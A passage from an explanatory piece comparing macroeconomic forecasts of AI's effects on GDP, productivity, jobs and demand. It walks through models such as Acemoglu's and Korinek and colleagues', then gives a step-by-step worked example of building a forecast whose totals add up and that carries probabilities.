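In the accounting example, a service that costs 100 in an economy of 1,000 becomes 80 percent cheaper. The theorem gives a gain of 8 percent (10% × 80%), or a GDP of 1,080. GDP reaches that level in the example if the AI uses resources taken from other production and every accountant finds an equally productive job. If the accountants stay idle instead, GDP falls to 980. The theorem assumes an efficient economy with no idle labor, so a forecast that relies on it alone leaves out the output lost to unemployment.

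The theorem is also most accurate for small changes, because it uses the activity's current share of GDP, which usually changes when the price falls a lot.

Nobody can measure AI's effect on every activity separately, so forecasters multiply four averages: the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of those for which firms will use it, the saving on labor costs, and labor's share of the total. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) arrives at

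20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with those of the three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
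| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

(Korinek and colleagues measure cost savings in logarithms, as 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. Multiplying the percentages shown here therefore gives too small a gain, especially in the extreme scenario.)

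None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times as large as Acemoglu's, but their result is ten times his because the differences multiply.

Acemoglu's early estimate is based on AI from 2023 or before. The 23 percent, for example, comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27 percent from trials of early AI assistants. The assumption about capability is now the most outdated. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, but they think its capabilities are already growing explosively, citing OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Raising only the share of tasks AI can affect, from 20 to 60 percent, would triple Acemoglu's estimate to 2.0 percent.

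Adoption is harder to judge. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that firms will use AI for 4.6 percent of tasks (20% × 23%) by about 2034. Korinek and colleagues put the figure for mid-2026 at 1.4 percent. They estimate that people make significant use of Anthropic's Claude on tasks that account for 14 percent of work, and assume that AI does a tenth of that work. Surveys found 18 percent of firms using AI in late 2025, but most used it for only a few tasks. If these figures are about right, AI use has reached almost a third of Acemoglu's total in two years, so his estimate is probably too low unless adoption stalls.

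The productivity data are not yet enough to settle this. With AI doing 1.4 percent of tasks, the formula gives a total TFP gain of about 0.3 percent so far, too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the data.

### Adding capital and job search

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. Their model starts from the same multiplication and adds the supply of capital and the time people need to find new work, both of which Hulten's theorem leaves out.

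Either workers or capital can do each task in the model. AI sometimes helps a worker do a task faster and sometimes takes the task over. The gain in TFP is the same in both cases, but when AI takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to capital, even if the saving is tiny. AI takes over 50, 75 and 90 percent of the work it affects in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest scenario, one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over, while no new tasks appear in the extreme scenario.

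By the start of 2030, GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above the no-AI baseline, depending on the scenario. These gains are much larger than the gains in total factor productivity (TFP) because firms also install more capital. In the substantial scenario, where GDP is 8.3 percent higher, TFP rises by 3.1 percent. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger, which adds about 5.6 percent to GDP, so more than half of the gain depends on investment. Higher unemployment lowers GDP by about 0.5 percent.

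The substantial and extreme scenarios require very large investment. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so an economy that would have produced 1,000 in 2030 without AI would have had capital of about 3,480. The substantial scenario adds 480 to that in three and a half years, or almost 140 a year, and the extreme scenario adds about 560 a year. Investment in this economy is normally 200 a year. The added amounts exclude the cost of replacing the new equipment as it wears out.

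The model does not track who would save or lend this money. It assumes that each 1 percent rise in what capital earns attracts 3 percent more capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose a high value because investors around the world finance AI computing capacity and firms can build it in a year or two. But if foreigners supply the money, part of the extra GDP belongs to them and does not count toward GNI.

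The assumption about capital also determines whether the average worker gains.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in what it earns | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and keep more of the gain. Even in the top row, the extreme scenario needs about 330 of extra investment a year, so the higher wage figures look optimistic.

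The other addition is job search. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, and people who lose those jobs can look for work in any occupation. But in the modest scenario, an hour of looking for a job outside cognitive work is 17 percent as effective as an hour of looking within it. This figure reproduces the recent pattern in which one in seven unemployed people who find work move between cognitive and other occupations. Korinek and colleagues lower it to 8 and 4 percent in the other scenarios, reasoning that moving gets harder when many people try it at once. They have no direct evidence for those values, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers. Unemployment reaches 3.9, 4.6 and 11.9 percent in the three scenarios.

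Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and write that none of the three can be ruled out today. The substantial scenario is the middle of the three, but it is not their central forecast. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

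The model cannot produce a slump caused by weak demand. People in it are unemployed only because pay in cognitive jobs falls too slowly and changing occupation takes time. Korinek and colleagues state that they leave out slow-moving prices and the effects of lost wages on spending, which cause the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model. The extreme scenario, with 11.9 percent unemployment and a 32 percent gain in GDP, therefore assumes that demand will hold up.

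The model also leaves out financial crises, political opposition and advances in robotics. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, though an unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs (quoted in Brown, 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*).

### The argument over double-digit growth

Some people in the AI industry expect far faster growth than even the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s.

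The argument for such rates is older than ChatGPT. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from 2021, points out that growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, although income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons why AI could speed up growth again, perhaps tenfold. First, doubling both workers and equipment more than doubles output, because more workers also have more ideas. Human populations grow too slowly to take full advantage of this, but a richer economy can quickly build more AI workers. Second, the AI workforce could expand very fast. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would give output a large one-time boost.

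A simple case shows what this requires. If machines did all the work, the economy would grow at the rate

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output and its chips last five years, so 20 percent of them wear out each year. If each dollar of capital produces $1.50 a year, the economy grows by 10 percent a year (0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2). A rack of AI chips earns almost that much per dollar at the lowest rent quoted in the Bank of Italy's study. But the average dollar of capital in Korinek and colleagues' model produces only about $0.29 a year. Explosive growth therefore requires capital that earns as much per dollar as AI chips do now, even after firms have installed vastly more of it.

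Very fast growth may not require full automation. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of tasks, and growth reaches 15 percent. The two models' growth estimates at that level of automation are closer than their reputations suggest.

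Models in which AI speeds up research predict faster growth. In the one that World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent is enough for explosive growth. The model assumes that each task keeps a constant share of spending however cheap it becomes, so the tasks that only people can do never become bottlenecks. The article acknowledges that with such bottlenecks, the growth caused by AI would trail off.

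In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, AI takes over about 9 percent of tasks and growth reaches 5.4 percent a year, but hardly any of that growth comes from research. Even in the "extreme" scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. They say this is probably a lower bound, because new ideas in their model do not make AI itself better at automating work.

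Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. They argue that it is unlikely within 10 to 15 years because five conditions would all have to hold:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, and do not shift to personal services or scarce physical goods (a form of Baumol's cost disease).
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
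4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

A list like this can make the outcome seem less likely than it is. The conditions are related, since an AI that can automate research can probably automate a lot of other work too. Treating them as independent, with a 70 percent chance each, would give only a 17 percent chance that all five hold. The fifth may not be necessary for a few years of very fast growth, since the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent almost entirely without it. The third deserves more attention than it usually gets, because both the demand models and the investment figures above suggest that it could fail.

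Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline, although they say they are not making a forecast. They suggest asking how rich a country will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy must grow by 4.7 percent a year to double in that time, and by 16.6 percent a year to become ten times as large.

Moll has also bet on slower growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession does not count, because the comparison is with the previous peak. Only humans count as persons under the terms.

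At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if it has a 20 percent chance of winning. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks its chance is higher than that and Moll thinks it is lower. Moll would also win if growth peaked at 12 percent, even though that would prove many forecasts of double-digit growth right.

The extreme scenario would narrowly win the bet for MacAskill's side. Its 15.4 percent growth rate is logarithmic, equivalent to an ordinary rate of 16.6 percent, or a little over 16 percent per person. The result could also depend on how statisticians measure output. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could in principle advance many times faster without changing real GDP growth much, as happens when a product becomes so cheap that it makes up only a tiny share of spending.

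### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected judgments instead of building a model. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). According to its working paper, the median respondent in every group expects GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0 percent for the medium term and 1.7 percent for the long term.

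The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance. If it happens, experts expect growth to rise to around 4 percent a year and the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages. Economists expect a retraining program to bring about 2.8 million people back into the labor force.

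The survey's respondents could allow for recessions, politics or anything else they thought important, which no model does. But nobody can check how they reached their answers, or whether a respondent's forecasts for growth and jobs are consistent. The survey also ended before most of the AI advances of 2026.

### Forecasts that allow for weaker demand

Oxford Economics includes weak demand in a large model of the world economy. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) explains that its forecasters set three inputs: how many tasks AI can do, how many of those tasks firms automate, and whether AI helps workers or replaces them. In the baseline, firms in most rich countries use AI for 80 percent of suitable tasks by 2040, and AI raises US productivity by about 3.5 percent over ten years.

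Oxford Economics projects world growth of 2.8 percent a year in the 2030s in its "AI Disruption" scenario, in which displaced workers spend less. It projects only 2.2 percent in its "AI Disappointment" scenario, because AI spreads slowly, firms that invested heavily in it cut back, and lower share prices weaken consumer spending.

Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that may hold AI investments, criticize other forecasters for predicting output, jobs and prices separately. Their model forecasts all three together. In it, AI adds about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years and permanently lowers prices by 7 to 8 percent, while weaker demand reduces inflation by a further 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year. They argue that cutting interest rates could not restore demand because the shortfall comes from lost wages, but here they confuse lost wages with total spending,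 a mistake also found in Citrini's memo.

Verschuere and Cameron also find that output in the industries most exposed to AI is already $642 billion above its pre-2022 trend. If AI caused all of that, it would have added about 2 percent to GDP, more than Acemoglu expected in a decade. But the gap could have other causes. In the Federal Reserve's comparison of industries, productivity was already growing faster in the exposed ones before generative AI arrived.

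### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Result | By when | Compared with | Unemployment | Demand | Policy and finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP +0.66% | About 2034 | No AI | None | Always sufficient | Left out |
| Korinek and colleagues | GDP +1.6%, +8.3% or +32% | Start of 2030 | No AI | 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9% | Always sufficient | No central bank or financial crises |
| Epoch AI | Growth above 20% a year | When AI automates 30% of tasks | Growth today | No figure | Always sufficient | Left out |
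| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4–5% a year | Next 10–15 years | Growth of about 2% | No figure | A condition for faster growth | No figures |
| Surveyed experts, if AI progress is rapid | Growth of about 4% a year | 2050 | Growth of 1.7–2.0% | 10 million fewer people in work | Up to each respondent | Up to each respondent |
| Santaniello and Moroz, Disruption | World growth of 2.8% a year | 2030s | Growth of 2.4%, including AI | Rises | Offsets part of the gain | Share prices and bond yields respond |
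| Verschuere and Cameron | US output +$2 trillion | Long run | No AI | 20 million jobs lost | Lowers inflation | Existing programs support displaced workers |

Several of the differences only reflect what each forecast measures and what it compares against. Acemoglu forecasts TFP, which in the substantial scenario rises by less than half as much as GDP. Santaniello and Moroz's baseline already includes AI, so their Disruption scenario would look better compared with an economy without it. Growth rates can also mislead when they cover different lengths of time. The substantial scenario's 5.4 percent growth is for a single year, at the end of which GDP is 8.3 percent above the baseline. The surveyed experts' 4 percent is lower, but growth of 4 percent instead of 2 for twenty years would leave GDP 47 percent higher.

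The estimates of job losses are also closer than they look. The survey counts people who leave the labor force, while Korinek and colleagues assume that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. The extreme scenario adds about 14 million unemployed people, not far above the survey's 10 million, though it does so twenty years sooner.

Other disagreements are about AI itself. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI does anywhere from 4 to 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030. Better measurements of what AI can do and how much firms use it could narrow that range, but economic theory can't.

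Forecasters who expect the same AI capabilities can still disagree about their economic effects. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many physical and cognitive tasks, yet the experts expect growth of only about 4 percent. The extreme scenario has 15 percent growth from cognitive work alone. The survey found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast it will arrive. One key disagreement is whether AI speeds up research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity once, with inventions like the microscope, which kept raising it by helping people discover more.

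Real output does not fall in any of these forecasts. In Acemoglu's estimate and in the models of Korinek and colleagues and Epoch AI, this is partly because demand is always sufficient. Demand does weaken in Santaniello and Moroz's Disruption and Disappointment scenarios, and world output keeps growing in both. But these are only two scenarios from one firm, so the forecasts' agreement that output will rise is weak evidence against the kind of slump Fornaro and Wolf describe.

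## How to build a forecast that adds up

Most published forecasts cover what AI lets an economy produce in much more detail than who will buy it. To cover both, a forecaster can work through the economy in order, using the figures from each step in the next. Suppose the example economy would have a GDP of 1,000 in 2030 without AI, of which workers would earn 600 and owners 400.

### Name the variable, the date and the baseline

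A prediction that AI will "shrink the economy by 3 percent" means little until the forecaster names the measure of GDP and the starting point. The University of Chicago's Clark Center (2026) avoids this problem in its survey of economists, which asks for the US unemployment rate in December 2026 and specifies the measure and the government report that will contain it. To decide whether a recession has occurred, the survey uses the dates set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

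In the example, the question is how far real GDP in 2030 will be above or below the no-AI baseline. Nobody can observe that baseline, so nobody can check the answer directly. The forecaster should therefore also publish the baseline (here, growth of 2 percent a year from a GDP of 924 in 2026) and predict GDP itself.

### Estimate the cost saving

Tasks worth 10 percent of GDP are open to AI, firms switch half of them by 2030, and AI does the switched tasks for 40 percent less. By Hulten's theorem, the saving is

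10% × 50% × 40% = 2% of GDP,

or 20. Assume that firms used to spend 50 on the switched tasks, all of it on wages, and that AI does the same work with resources worth 30 that other producers could have used.

The share of tasks open to AI is hard to measure. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, counts five competing measures of exposure to AI, each with different results, according to Fortune (2026). If the true share were 5 percent instead of 10, the saving would be 1 percent of GDP, and if it were 15 percent, the saving would be 3 percent.

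### Estimate displacement and rehiring

The displaced workers used to earn 50. Suppose that by 2030, 60 percent of their labor is employed again in equally productive jobs and 40 percent is idle. The economy loses 20 of output from the idle labor, which cancels the saving, so total output is unchanged.

| Displaced labor left idle | Cost saving | Value of idle labor | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 1,020 |
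| 20% | 20 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 | 990 |
| 100% | 20 | 50 | 970 |

As with the accountants, output falls when the idle share exceeds the percentage saving on each task, which is 40 percent here. Switching more tasks makes the gain or loss bigger but does not change that threshold.

The "technological displacement" scenario from Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), is much like the middle row. In this scenario, published in the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the normal unemployment rate rises from 4.1 to 5.5 percent. The remaining workers become productive enough to leave GDP unchanged, but their pay does not rise to match, so the labor share falls. The OBR assumed that the effects of higher unemployment and higher productivity on output would cancel. In the example they cancel only because the idle share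 happens to equal the percentage saving.

The forecaster also has to decide why the labor is idle. Assume that these workers lack the skills employers want, so extra spending would not get them hired and potential output is 1,000. If they were idle only because firms had too few customers, potential output would be 1,020.

### Divide the income

Wages fall by 50 when firms switch the tasks and recover by 30 when workers find new jobs, which leaves total wages at 580. If firms keep the whole cost saving, profits rise to 420. GDP is still 1,000, but the labor share is 58 percent instead of 60.

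If rehired workers had to accept lower pay, the forecaster would also have to decide how much of their lost pay reflected lost production, as with the accountants.

### Derive what each group will spend

Workers consume 90 percent of their income, or 522, and owners consume 40 percent, or 168. Total consumption is 690, which is 10 less than without AI. With 200 of investment and 100 of government purchases, planned spending is 990. Demand falls short by 10 even though AI has not reduced what the economy can produce.

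### Add investment, trade and policy

Building AI systems adds to spending. If firms invest an extra 15 in AI equipment and import 10 of it, spending on domestic output rises by 5, which cuts the shortfall from 10 to 5 while the investment continues. If firms bought the AI service itself from abroad for 30 a year, the shortfall would rise from 10 to 40, unless exports rose.

Suppose there is no extra investment and the AI runs at home, so the shortfall is 10. As in the earlier example, each percentage point cut from the interest rate adds 20 to investment, so a cut of half a point closes the gap. The government could also close it by buying 10 more or by moving 20 from owners to workers. If nobody responds, firms cut production until output equals planned spending:

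Y = 0.69Y + 300, which gives Y ≈ 968.

The policy response therefore makes a difference of 32 to output, more than the cost saving from AI, so forecasters need to justify the response they assume. In early 2026, Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, argued that AI would raise output and allow rate cuts. Academic economists polled by the Financial Times dismissed the argument, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

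Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke describes a related problem in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). The Bank bases its main forecast on the interest rates that financial markets expect. If its own policymakers expect different rates, the forecast does not fully reflect their view of the economy.

### Set prices

The example so far assumes that firms keep the saving as profit. If competition makes them pass all of it on to customers instead, the average price level falls by 2 percent, so nominal GDP is 980 while real GDP is still 1,000. Wages of 580 now buy what 592 did before, and profits of 400 buy what 408 did. Workers lose 8 in real terms instead of 20, and because they spend a larger share of their income than owners do, the demand shortfall shrinks from 10 to 4.

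Prices therefore change the spending figures from an earlier step, so the forecaster has to redo them. The OBR works in rounds for a similar reason. It sends a first economic forecast to government departments, which use it to forecast taxes and public spending. The OBR then uses those results in a second forecast.

### Check that the totals agree

If firms keep the saving, the results are as follows.

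| | No AI | AI, with a rate cut | AI, with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Consumption | 700 | 690 | 668 |
| Investment | 200 | 210 | 200 |
| Government purchases | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 968 |
| Labor income | 600 | 580 | 561 |
| Capital income | 400 | 420 | 406 |

(Labor and capital income in the last column add up to 968 before rounding.)

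With the rate cut, production adds up to 1,000 because other producers lose resources worth 30 to AI and gain rehired workers who produce 30. Income and spending also come to 1,000. Saving is 310, which equals investment of 210 plus the government's deficit of 100.

Reporting GDP alone would hide most of what happens. With the rate cut, output is the same as it would have been without AI, but labor income is 3 percent lower and capital income is 5 percent higher. Without the cut, output is 3 percent lower and labor income is 6 percent lower, while capital income is almost 2 percent higher.

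Large economic models keep these totals equal automatically, but Bernanke points out that every central bank also uses judgment to adjust its models' results. A forecaster who changes one figure by hand has to find the figure that offsets it. For example, the OBR expects the British government to borrow less by 2030, and it expects most of the offset to come from households, which go from saving more than they invest to borrowing.

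### Convert levels into growth rates

A level is how large GDP is at a given date, and a growth rate is how fast it got there. Over four years,

average growth = (GDP in 2030 ÷ GDP in 2026)^(1/4) − 1.

| GDP in 2030 | Compared with no AI | Average growth, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | +2.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 968 | −3.2% | 1.2% |

If the slump developed evenly over four years, GDP would still rise every year, though slowly, and there would be no recession. If the whole loss came in 2030 instead, GDP would fall by 1.3 percent that year.

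The cost saving raises the level of GDP once. If all displaced workers find equal jobs, growth is 2.5 percent until 2030 and then returns to 2 percent unless AI takes over more tasks or gets cheaper. Extending the 2.5 percent indefinitely would count the same gain again every four years. Expressing a gain in the level of GDP as time can also help. Korinek and colleagues describe the 1.6 percent gain in their modest scenario as ten extra months of ordinary growth.

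A revision to published GDP can change the forecast level of GDP without changing the forecast growth rate. Econbrowser, for example, builds a path for GDP by applying economists' growth forecasts to the latest published figure. When BEA raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026, that alone was enough to move the whole path up.

### Attach probabilities

Bernanke distinguishes an unconditional forecast, which predicts what is likely to happen, from a conditional one, which predicts what would happen under certain assumptions. "Output will be 3 percent lower if 40 percent of displaced labor stays idle and nobody responds to weak demand" is conditional. It could be correct whether those conditions have a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of occurring. If they never occur, no data can directly show whether the forecast was right.

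A scenario without a probability is therefore not a forecast. People who write such scenarios often acknowledge this, as Citrini did. The OBR (2026) labels its projections for the next 50 years "Not forecasts" in its slides.

Bernanke recommends scenarios for comparing policies, testing what happens if a key assumption is wrong, and finding the source of past errors. Suppose the forecast for 2030 GDP was 1,000, assuming that 40 percent of displaced labor would stay idle. GDP turns out to be 985, and 60 percent stayed idle. Rerunning the example with the correct share gives 990, so the mistake about rehiring explains 10 of the shortfall of 15, and something else explains the other 5. The OBR has assessed its scenarios for the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock in this way.

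The example becomes a forecast once it has two possible idle shares instead of one. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that 20 percent of displaced labor stays idle and a 30 percent chance that 60 percent does. Rapid automation could both leave more people idle and catch policymakers unprepared, so the two risks are related. Suppose the chance of no policy response is 10 percent if the idle share is low and 40 percent if it is high.

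| Idle share | Policy response | Probability | GDP | Labor income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 63% | 1,010 | 590 | 420 |
| 20% | No | 7% | 974 | 569 | 405 |
| 60% | Yes | 18% | 990 | 570 | 420 |
| 60% | No | 12% | 961 | 553 | 408 |
| Average | | | 998 | 581 | 417 |

The most likely result is a 1 percent gain in output, but there is a 37 percent chance of a loss, and the average is slightly below the baseline. It is much more certain who gains, since labor income is below 600 and capital income is above 400 in all four cases. That result depends on firms keeping the cost saving as profit.

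Overall, the chance of no policy response is 19 percent. A forecaster who treated it as unrelated to the idle share would give the worst case a probability of about 6 percent (30% × 19%), half the correct figure. The same forecaster would put the chance of any loss at 43 percent instead of 37, so bad outcomes would look more frequent but less severe.

Favorable assumptions can be related too. Economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* named shortages of chips and energy as limits on growth. Such shortages would lead firms to switch fewer tasks to AI, which would reduce both the cost saving and the number of displaced workers. A forecast would therefore contradict itself if it assumed that scarce chips would keep displacement low but still included a large saving.

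### Learn from the record on recessions

Forecasters have rarely seen recessions coming. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They found 153 recessions, defined as years in which real GDP fell. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted a fall in only 5 of them. By October of the recession year, it predicted a fall in 118.

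| Average private forecast, April of the year before | GDP then fell | GDP then grew |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in GDP | 5 | 8 |
| Growth | 148 | 1,145 |

When the average forecast was for growth, GDP still fell about 11 percent of the time. Recessions occurred 12 percent of the time in the whole sample, so a forecast of growth that far ahead offered almost no reassurance. The economists who told the FT-Booth survey that they expected no recession before 2029 may be right, but their agreement should not lower estimates of the risk by much.

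In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was almost 6 percentage points too high. A year later, with the recession usually under way, it was still 2 points too high. The IMF did about as badly as private forecasters. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of a larger set of downturns by the spring of the year they happened.

An and colleagues found that forecasters miss strong booms too. Forecasters revise their predictions in the right direction, but too slowly. If forecasts of AI's economic effects have the same problem, the usual predictions may be too close to normal growth, whether AI raises growth or lowers it.

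Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it seems. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* describes research showing that forecasters are strongly influenced by the previous month's average forecast. Twenty similar forecasts may therefore contain little more information than a few independent ones.

This doesn't justify predicting a recession every year. Bernanke notes that many economists expected one in the United States in 2023, but growth stayed strong. Forecasts can also be useful despite large errors. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite big misses in recent years.

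Forecasters can use past errors to set a range. The OBR predicted in March 2026 that the British economy would grow by 1.1 percent that year. From its past errors, it calculated a one-in-five chance of growth above 3 percent and a similar chance of a fall of more than 0.75 percent. It publishes such ranges as fan charts, which shade the more and less likely outcomes around a central forecast. Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts because their conceptual foundations are weak. The OBR warns that its charts assume future errors will resemble past ones. That assumption is a particular problem when forecasting AI's effects, because no past error came from automation as fast as in the most alarming scenarios. A range based on past errors is therefore a reasonable minimum, and a forecaster who takes those scenarios seriously should widen it.

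### Decide what evidence would change the forecast

A forecaster should write down in advance which observations would favor each case.

| Case | Output | Unemployment | Inflation and interest rates | AI investment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Rising | Rising | Steady, or higher at first | Strong | Falling |
| Demand shortfall | Falling | Rising | Falling | Weakens after sales do | Falling |
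| Investment bust | Slowing or falling | Rising, first among builders and suppliers | Falling | Falls first | Little change |
| Redistribution | Stable | Stable | Steady | Could go either way | Falling |

No single measure is enough to distinguish AI disruption from other shocks. In three of the OBR's four alternative scenarios, unemployment is higher than in the central forecast, but for different reasons. In a cyclical downturn, it peaks at 6.8 percent, GDP falls for a year, inflation and interest rates drop, and output later recovers fully. In the technological displacement scenario, GDP does not change but the labor share falls. In the third scenario, which does not involve AI, higher employment costs such as payroll taxes lead firms to employ fewer people. GDP is lower and the labor share is unchanged.

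The labor share is just as ambiguous. It falls in the OBR's displacement scenario, but it also falls temporarily in the cyclical downturn because pay grows more slowly. In the worked example it falls by 2 points in four years, or half a point a year. The official US share fell almost twice as fast over the past year, for reasons that may have little to do with AI.

Inflation can be misleading early on because it may rise even as the labor market weakens, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model. A central bank that looked only at inflation might raise interest rates and turn displacement into a demand shortfall. A jump in energy prices could also hide a shortfall that had already begun.

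An investment bust and a demand shortfall caused by lost wages look much the same once output is falling, so the best way to tell them apart is to check whether AI investment or consumer spending fell first.

National averages can also hide displacement. According to Fortune, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI's effect on jobs shows up only when the data are split by age and exposure to AI. The share of adults in work is a useful second measure because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

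Steady economic data do little so far to show which scenario is right, because the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' model would all have produced small effects by now. The three were within a few tenths of a percent of GDP of one another until mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

Delays and revisions make the signals harder to use. The United States publishes its unemployment rate within weeks, but GDP estimates take longer and keep changing. BEA's revision to third-quarter 2026 growth was larger than many estimates of AI's contribution. The NBER did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier.

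Revisions to the data can change who seems to have gained. In 2013 the OBR compared the growth of British workers' pay with that of their productivity. Statisticians have since revised pay growth down and productivity growth up, so workers kept less of what they produced than the 2013 data showed. A forecaster looking for redistribution should wait for several quarters of data from the same set of revisions.

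An ambiguous signal should change a probability by a limited amount. In the worked example, the chance of a demand shortfall with no policy response is 19 percent. Suppose inflation drops below 2 percent, and that this would happen in 60 percent of cases with such a shortfall and 20 percent of cases without one. The updated probability is

(0.19 × 0.60) ÷ (0.19 × 0.60 + 0.81 × 0.20) = 41%.

The evidence has more than doubled the probability of a demand shortfall, but a shortfall is still less likely than not. If unemployment then rose, the forecaster could not repeat the calculation as though the rise were independent evidence, because weak demand, an investment bust and displacement can all raise unemployment.
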